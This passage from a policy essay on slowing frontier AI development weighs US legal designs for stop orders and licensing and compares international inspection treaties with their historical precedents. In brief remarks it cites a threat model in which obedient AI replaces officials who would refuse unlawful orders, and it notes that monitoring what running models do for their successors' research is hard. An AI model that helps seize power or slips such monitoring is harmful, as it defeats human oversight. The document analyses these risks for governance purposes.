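| Inspector general | Misuse of private records | Slows routine work | Weak |
| GAO audits | Uneven enforcement | Findings arrive late and bind nobody | Survives |
| Sunset clause | Permanent emergencies | May expire at a bad moment | Survives |
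| Four votes out of five | One-party decisions | Deadlock | Blocks orders, but lets the president paralyse the body |
| Powers split across branches | One official controlling every step | Slower, with gaps between offices | Survives outside the executive |

### Free-speech limits on licensing models

A developer could also challenge a pacing law under the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and the government told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, a federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the publishing restrictions unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never finished because the government had loosened the rules.

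Lawyers therefore still disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a safety law restricts weights because of what they enable, not what they express. The Cato Institute essay objects that people develop and use AI largely for expression, which the Constitution protects. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections.

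Courts defined those protections in censorship cases. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland law that made cinemas submit films to a board before showing them. It held that the censor, not the cinema, must go to court and prove its case, that any ban before then must be brief, and that the court must rule promptly. ARI's 72-hour rule comes close to this. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme with such procedures would probably survive a court challenge.

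One objection to Vagle's advice is that it will have slowed the government down for nothing if judges later decide weights are not speech. The film rules also fit some decisions better than others. Publishing a model's weights looks a little like publishing a book, but a training run communicates nothing to anyone outside the company. Still, the same procedures make it harder for the government to retaliate against a developer for its ordinary speech, which is probably in more danger than its weights. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic did so partly because the Pentagon had punished the company for its public statements.

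Limits on chips raise the smallest free-speech problem because, according to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment does not cover hardware. Secrecy orders on research, which they discuss as a way to keep dangerous methods from spreading, raise the largest. To stop publication, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Disclosure requirements fall in between. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected xAI's challenge to a state law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data. The judge reasoned that the summaries help customers choose between models. Compute minimums would require companies to publish safety research, which doesn't obviously help customers choose. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting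 a company keep such research secret if it counted the chips used for it towards its capability allowance.

### Rules for the government's own AI

A cap that covers federal agencies and their contractors would stop a government project from pulling ahead while private companies slow down. Enforcing it would be awkward because the president would control both the project and the body inspecting it. Congress has more leverage through its control of spending. It could bar agencies from funding any training run that breaks the cap, and let GAO staff with security clearances check compliance. The cap would slow the military's AI work relative to foreign rivals, so Congress would face pressure to grant exceptions.

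The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a similar check on how the government uses AI. It responds to the concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* that obedient AI systems could replace people who might refuse an unlawful order. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a description of the model, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Congress would then vote on an ordinary bill approving that system. Officials who wilfully broke the ban and companies that knowingly helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

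Today Congress can usually stop a president's use of AI only by overriding his veto. Under the default ban, the president would need Congress to pass a bill, so 41 senators could normally block him.

The essay responds to the objection that Congress is too gridlocked and knows too little to do this. It proposes giving Congress its own AI research office, with separate staff for each party, and notes that lawmakers already make detailed decisions about weapons purchases. It also argues that automating government would go badly without closer oversight. That is a good reason to want a capable Congress, but it doesn't show that the current one could do this. A deadlocked Senate could keep a useful system from investigators for years, or lawmakers might approve everything in one vague clause of the annual defence bill.

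Enforcement is another weak point, because the president's own Justice Department would bring the prosecutions. The proposal compares its penalties to those of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not granted. The government has apparently never prosecuted anyone under that act. The plan also pre-approves development and testing, so it would complement a cap on the government's projects but could not replace one.

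### A citizens' assembly

All these safeguards leave officials or lawmakers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants the public to decide. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments. Members of such assemblies are normally chosen by lottery, like jurors, and they hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations. Because neither officials nor developers would be in charge, the assembly would be hard for either to capture.

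Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from August, describes how a global process might work. Developers would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and produce a draft within months. People would then revise it in online discussions. Finally, national assemblies would feed into a global one, which the United Nations could convene. The result would carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

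Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity. She also cites an Economist investigation of 25 models, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Relying on chatbots is hard to reconcile with her September aim of independence from the developers, since the companies under the cap would run the first stage. *Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of her book on replacing elected politicians, makes the broader criticism that her ideas would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". Voters cannot remove someone chosen by lottery the way they can remove an elected representative.

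The more practical objection to citizens' assemblies is that they are slow. The 150 citizens in France's climate convention took about nine months to report, which is half of the AI Futures Project's danger period. Parliament then weakened many of their proposals. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, concludes that assemblies should not diagnose incidents or choose emergency responses. They could set limits on emergency action in advance and judge afterwards whether officials had respected those limits.

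That division also suits American law. An assembly whose decisions bound companies would exercise executive power without answering to the president, which the Supreme Court has now ruled out. An advisory assembly could still answer useful questions, such as whether a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe is tolerable, and Congress could write the assembly's answer into a statute.

### One stop order under two designs

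Suppose a developer has publicly refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance, and an official wants to punish it. The company is two months into a four-month training run. Its model is no more dangerous than its competitors', but the official persuades the commerce secretary to halt the run.

Under a weak design, the statute lets the secretary stop any run that poses an "unacceptable risk" for 90 days, and renew the order without limit. It doesn't list the risks, set a public threshold or require the secretary to explain the order. A company that receives an order has to stop its run. It can negotiate, as Anthropic did over Fable, and might restart after about 19 days, but it might have to give up its policy on surveillance in return. Outsiders would never learn whether the risk was real.

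The company could sue instead. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in California, Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth announced it, according to the Institute for Law & AI essay. That was quick, and Anthropic had strong evidence of retaliation. If the judge waits, as the Washington court did, the company may need a final judgment, which took 181 days in California. By then the secretary would have renewed the order twice, and the company's competitors would have had six more months to develop their models. An appeal could take much longer. Slaughter's case took 15 months from her dismissal to the Supreme Court's ruling.

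A strong design would combine ARI's court procedure with a closed list of risks, a published test and an independent office that answers to Congress and measures every developer's models. The statute would let developers train models unless officials make a specific finding, giving developers a legal right they can defend in court. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to make this right clear. ARI does not say how long the court should have, so I assume 14 days.

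The secretary now has to name a listed risk and attach the evidence. The independent office's records show that the model is below the threshold, and that a competitor kept training a model that scored higher. Many officials would give up at this point. If the secretary signs the order anyway, the company stops training, but it gets the reasons at once and Congress gets a copy. Government lawyers must defend the order to a judge within 72 hours, or it lapses and the company has lost three days. If they defend it, it still lapses after 17 days at the latest, unless the judge finds substantial evidence.

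| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to go to court | The company | The government |
| Officials back down or the company settles | About 19 days, on the government's terms | 0 to 3 days |
| A judge acts quickly | About 27 days | 17 days at most |
| A judge defers to officials | 181 days or more | Until an appeal succeeds, but only after a finding of substantial evidence |

The same timetable would apply to a model that really was dangerous. Officials could halt it just as fast under either design, but the strong design would give them at most 17 days to convince a judge. Finishing a 12-person-month review in that time would take about 21 people working on nothing else, and Congress's 2026 appropriation for CAISI would pay for 22 posts in total. With an office that small, the strong design would protect companies well but leave the public poorly protected.

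The official can also get around both designs by asking the company to stop without issuing an order. SAN, citing The Guardian, reports that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June, the government was approving access "customer by customer", and Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' consent first. A judge would have had no order to review. Congress could require officials to log such requests and send the logs to its committees, and could forbid officials to penalise companies that refuse, but a company may still agree if it expects to need the same official's approval soon.

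## Extending the body across borders

The stronger of those two designs relies on American judges, who have no authority over a data centre in China. Once a cap covers two countries, each government has to find out what the other's companies are doing, and there is no court that both will obey.

The AI Futures Project thinks that much the same caps would work internationally, and that the main gain would be time. An agreement could provide years and possibly decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone, because it would also hold back the countries that are catching up. Officials could then try the caps that are hardest to run, such as a limit on risk.

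The body would become harder to run, though, because two governments would have to agree on its auditors, and each would probably demand more access than a domestic auditor needs. A hurried start would also be more disruptive, because two rivals that had not prepared might each have to switch off most of their AI chips, since neither could otherwise be sure that the other had stopped training.

### Three designs

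The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world stops training new models. Training resumes after long negotiations, on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that chips go to data centres that both countries audit.

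In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would begin with America's allies. It would write common standards for training runs above a compute threshold, initially about 10^26 operations, and check that members followed them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export the most advanced AI chips to any country that fell short of those standards. Losing access to these chips would be serious because only a few countries can make them or the machines that produce them, and a stockpile goes out of date within a few years. Belfield expects China to stay out, at least at first.

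The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has written the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid research that makes general AI more capable. These restrictions could last for decades, so the agreement is closer to a halt than to pacing, but it is useful here because it sets out how two hostile states would police each other.

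| | Plan A | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, then other countries | US allies, probably without China | Any country, under a council of the United States and China |
| Voting | Majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power | No rule proposed | Both council members must agree |
| Inspection | Each country helps audit the other's data centres | Remote checks, later visits to the largest data centres | Continuous checks at declared sites, plus up to 20 surprise inspections per country a year |
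| Sanctions | If the deal fails, destruction of chips added under it | No imports of advanced chips | Trade sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, force |

Some designs combine these features. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the United States, China and every country that makes advanced chips found an agency together, and then restrict exports to countries that refuse to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several other proposals that would allow the largest training runs only in a single international laboratory, with thresholds as low as 10^23 operations. Whoever controlled that laboratory would have the most capable models in the world, so capturing it would be worth far more than capturing an inspectorate.

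### What a veto protects

Under the MIRI draft, the council can act only if the United States and China agree, and either can overrule the technical staff. Neither government would join a body that could outvote it on something this important, but the rule also protects a government that cheats. A surprise inspection needs the council's consent, so either government could block one at its own sites. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

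Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its voting rule is the opposite. The convention's inspections go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop them. No member had requested one when MIRI published its draft, so a good voting rule does not guarantee that governments will request inspections.

Inspectors could also use their veto for commercial advantage. Under the draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the training facility. A Chinese inspector could refuse an American company's run to help a Chinese company, and the American company could not ask a judge to overrule the refusal.

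If the council deadlocks, the remaining means of enforcement is force. A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips involved, normally after trying sanctions, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on it could veto any finding against itself. The threat of attack might deter a small country. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to bomb the other's data centres, so if one cheated, the other would realistically respond by starting to race again.

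Plan A has no vetoes. Under its rule, quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, countries ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. The essay objects that this isn't much of a rule, because the strongest states would decide each case by pressure and the agreement would only make them better informed. That seems right, though pressure would also decide what the two members of MIRI's council agreed to. With a written veto, a weaker party at least knows in advance what it can refuse.

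### Who inspects and what they learn

The simplest inspections need little expertise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Deciding who employs the inspectors is harder. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials do much of the work, because Scher and colleagues think each government will trust only its own analysis. Both the country requesting a surprise visit and the country receiving it must approve the team. In another version of the treaty, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency does the continuous checking. Its staff would be more independent of the two governments, but either government might doubt their reports.

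Trade secrets are a bigger problem in an international regime than in a domestic one, where an inspector's main duty is to keep one company's methods from its competitors. Under the MIRI draft, a company planning a run above 10^22 operations must show the technical staff its training code and data. The staff view the data under supervision, and inspectors may not take any away. But the technical body must pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing, so a French company's code could reach two foreign governments. The draft limits the damage by restricting these runs to methods on an approved list, so the code should contain few new ideas.

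Belfield's inspectors would learn the least. An inspector could send a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip and time the reply. A late reply would suggest the chip was busy with an unreported training run, but the inspector would learn nothing about the work itself. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Such limited checks could help find a large hidden training run, but they could not show whether a company was using its newest model for research.

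Under Plan A the companies would publish their research methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. The AI Futures Project does not recommend publication for the United States alone, because it would give away the country's lead. In a joint deal, publication would make cheating easier to spot and give companies less reason to do capability research, since competitors would share the results. The United States would lose less if Chinese companies would have stolen the methods anyway.

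One reader of Plan A proposed the reverse, with advanced work open only to researchers with security clearances, and American and Chinese officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that if someone then discovered a very efficient algorithm for building superintelligence, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. But publication would give the discovery to everyone, including groups outside the agreement. Neither approach works well if such an algorithm exists and runs on a modest number of chips.

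### Chips outside the deal and chips left over

An agreement between the two leading countries does not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped AI development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would reach the frontier in a couple of years. The AI Futures Project calls chips that no inspector monitors "dark compute," whether they are in a non-member country or hidden in a member state.

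The MIRI draft would let people keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without inspection. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. A thousand hidden H100s, worth about $31 million, could reach it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore have governments use sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers to find existing chips, instead of only tracking new ones. The draft gives governments 120 days to do this, which seems very short for searching private companies and military sites.

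Better algorithms would make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would match a run of 10^24 today. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Belfield assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous clusters, and concedes that the scheme is much less attractive if they don't.

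Chips inside the agreement could cause a sudden jump in research speed if it collapses. Suppose the company with a million chips uses half of them for capability research until an agreement cuts that share to 5 per cent, and its chip count then doubles every year. After three years it has eight million chips, of which 400,000 do capability research. If the agreement ends and the company goes back to using half, another 3.6 million chips switch to capability research at once. In Gan's model, where speed rises with the square root of compute, research would go about three times as fast as the day before, and 2.8 times as fast as before the agreement.

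Plan A's answer is to destroy the chips added since the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that each country's rival would control. In the example, the company would lose seven million chips and return to roughly its original speed. This threat would discourage either side from leaving, but most of those chips would be serving customers, so pulling the switch would cripple businesses that had nothing to do with the dispute. A hacker who gained control of the switch could cause the same damage.

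The MIRI draft instead requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. It is hard to imagine anyone enforcing the clause against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches as an option, along with chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence.

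### How earlier inspectors got their powers

The IAEA took 40 years to acquire the inspection powers it has now. Governments founded it in 1957, and its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield notes. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons had to accept checks on all their nuclear material, under a model agreement from the early 1970s. In practice, inspectors mostly visited places that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been inspecting.

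In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Four years later the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access, but only in countries that accept it. Belfield takes the IAEA's history as a reason to start small and let an AI agency's powers grow. But discoveries of cheating drove much of the IAEA's growth, and an AI agency might not get a second chance after a country secretly trained a dangerous model.

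The US On-Site Inspection Agency is a better guide to how quickly an inspection body can start work. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The Pentagon set up the agency in January 1988, and its inspectors began visiting Soviet sites that July. The agency also escorted Soviet inspectors around American bases, and one of its deputy directors came from the FBI to guard against spying. At first, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, the same number as in the MIRI draft. Inspectors also stayed permanently outside a missile factory in each country, where they could weigh and scan departing vehicles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

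An American pacing body could take on the same two jobs, inspecting abroad and escorting foreign inspectors at home, but it should not expect to start within seven months of a signature. Negotiators had worked on the missile treaty, with interruptions, for six years, and missiles are large objects that inspectors can count and watch being destroyed. Scher and colleagues think that measuring a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside would give clues but not enough assurance. The missile treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a banned missile.

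### When a member uses the inspectors for itself

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring technology does not remove the need for trust, because each side must still believe that the other will not use inspections to gather intelligence. Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows why a government might doubt this.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, known as UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission borrowed most of its experts and much of its equipment from governments, especially the United States. Iraq repeatedly accused it of spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras, and had used it to listen to the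 Iraqi military for about three years without telling the commission.

By then the inspectors had already left, in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for using force against a country that obstructs inspectors, but after it Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose staff were UN employees rather than on loan from governments.

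The MIRI draft has some of the features that made the spying possible, including cameras and inspectors supplied by governments. It deals with part of the problem by making the intelligence link open, because Washington and Beijing would both receive all the data and each would know the other had it. Other members would not get this access, and one side could still hide a transmitter in a camera. Each country would at least need the right to take the other's equipment apart before it is installed.

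A powerful member can also try to remove the body's head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and campaigned to remove him. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was making its case against Saddam Hussein. He believes that this was the real reason the United States wanted him removed.

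In April 2002 the members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. In July 2003, four months after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. The tribunal, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, held that officials could not be independent if governments could end their appointments at will. It awarded him damages and his lost salary, but he did not get the job back.

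Under the MIRI draft, both governments would have to agree to dismiss the head of the technical body, so neither could repeat the 2002 campaign alone. But the head serves a four-year term and needs both governments' approval for a second, which gives each of them leverage over a head who wants to stay. A single, longer term would remove that leverage. Belfield's agency would be more exposed to political pressure, because its main sanction depends on a few countries that make chips. The US government could ask it to find a country non-compliant for reasons that had more to do with trade than with AI.

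### Where Washington and Beijing stand

As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Trump's opposition to robust regulation extends to international bodies. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

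China is friendlier to international governance in principle. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and the government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Even when the foreign ministry criticised Amodei's essay, it objected that confrontation would disrupt global governance. However, supporting a new organisation requires little of Beijing and doesn't show whether China would accept limits on its own companies.

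The AI Futures Project thinks a treaty may not be needed at first. China might copy an American cap because it also wants AI development to go safely, and the two countries could then tighten or loosen their caps in response to each other. Domestic pacing would also give American officials practice. There is little evidence yet that China would follow, since its AI rules mostly control model outputs rather than how fast models improve.

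People who want a deal disagree about whether to press China or reassure it. IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage, and Amodei makes a similar argument. Each new control also gives Beijing more reason to think the real purpose is to hold China back. Belfield's proposed agreement would let a country buy chips again once it met the agency's standards. That offer loses value as China's own chips improve. In 2024, Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was years if not decades away.

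### What to prepare before a treaty

IFP wants American officials to use their existing talks with China on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and to prepare ways of checking compliance. IFP would not wait for either government to change its position first. Countries with national AI institutes would do similar work together. None of this would commit anyone to slow down. IFP's broader test is that early measures should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves less dangerous than people fear.

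Six of IFP's 23 recommendations are about building the technology for such checks. CAISI and the industry would lead a consortium to build prototypes, run shared hardware laboratories and hold prize competitions paid for by philanthropists. The consortium would also coordinate construction of a data centre where outsiders could verify everything. Government research agencies would fund longer-term work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help.

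The AI Futures Project's priority is equipment that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Scher and colleagues explain that this may be possible because, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Slower cables could therefore prevent training while still letting models run. If both countries could install such equipment quickly, neither would have to switch off most of its chips to begin a pause.

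The equipment would not stop a model from doing research on its successor, because that only requires running the model. When MIRI published its draft in 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. Since then, Anthropic's models have beaten people at speeding up training, so inspectors would now have to check what running models were doing. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks are much harder and might become impossible as models improve, which is a strong reason to start early.

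Like much of the current research, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers whether ways of tracking chips and enforcing limits are technically feasible, but not whether companies or governments would tolerate them. Tests inside real data centres would help answer both questions. But IFP's plan depends on CAISI, which would have to help lead the consortium, test models and draft the guidelines. Congress would first have to approve the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI, since the 2026 appropriation pays for only about 22 posts.
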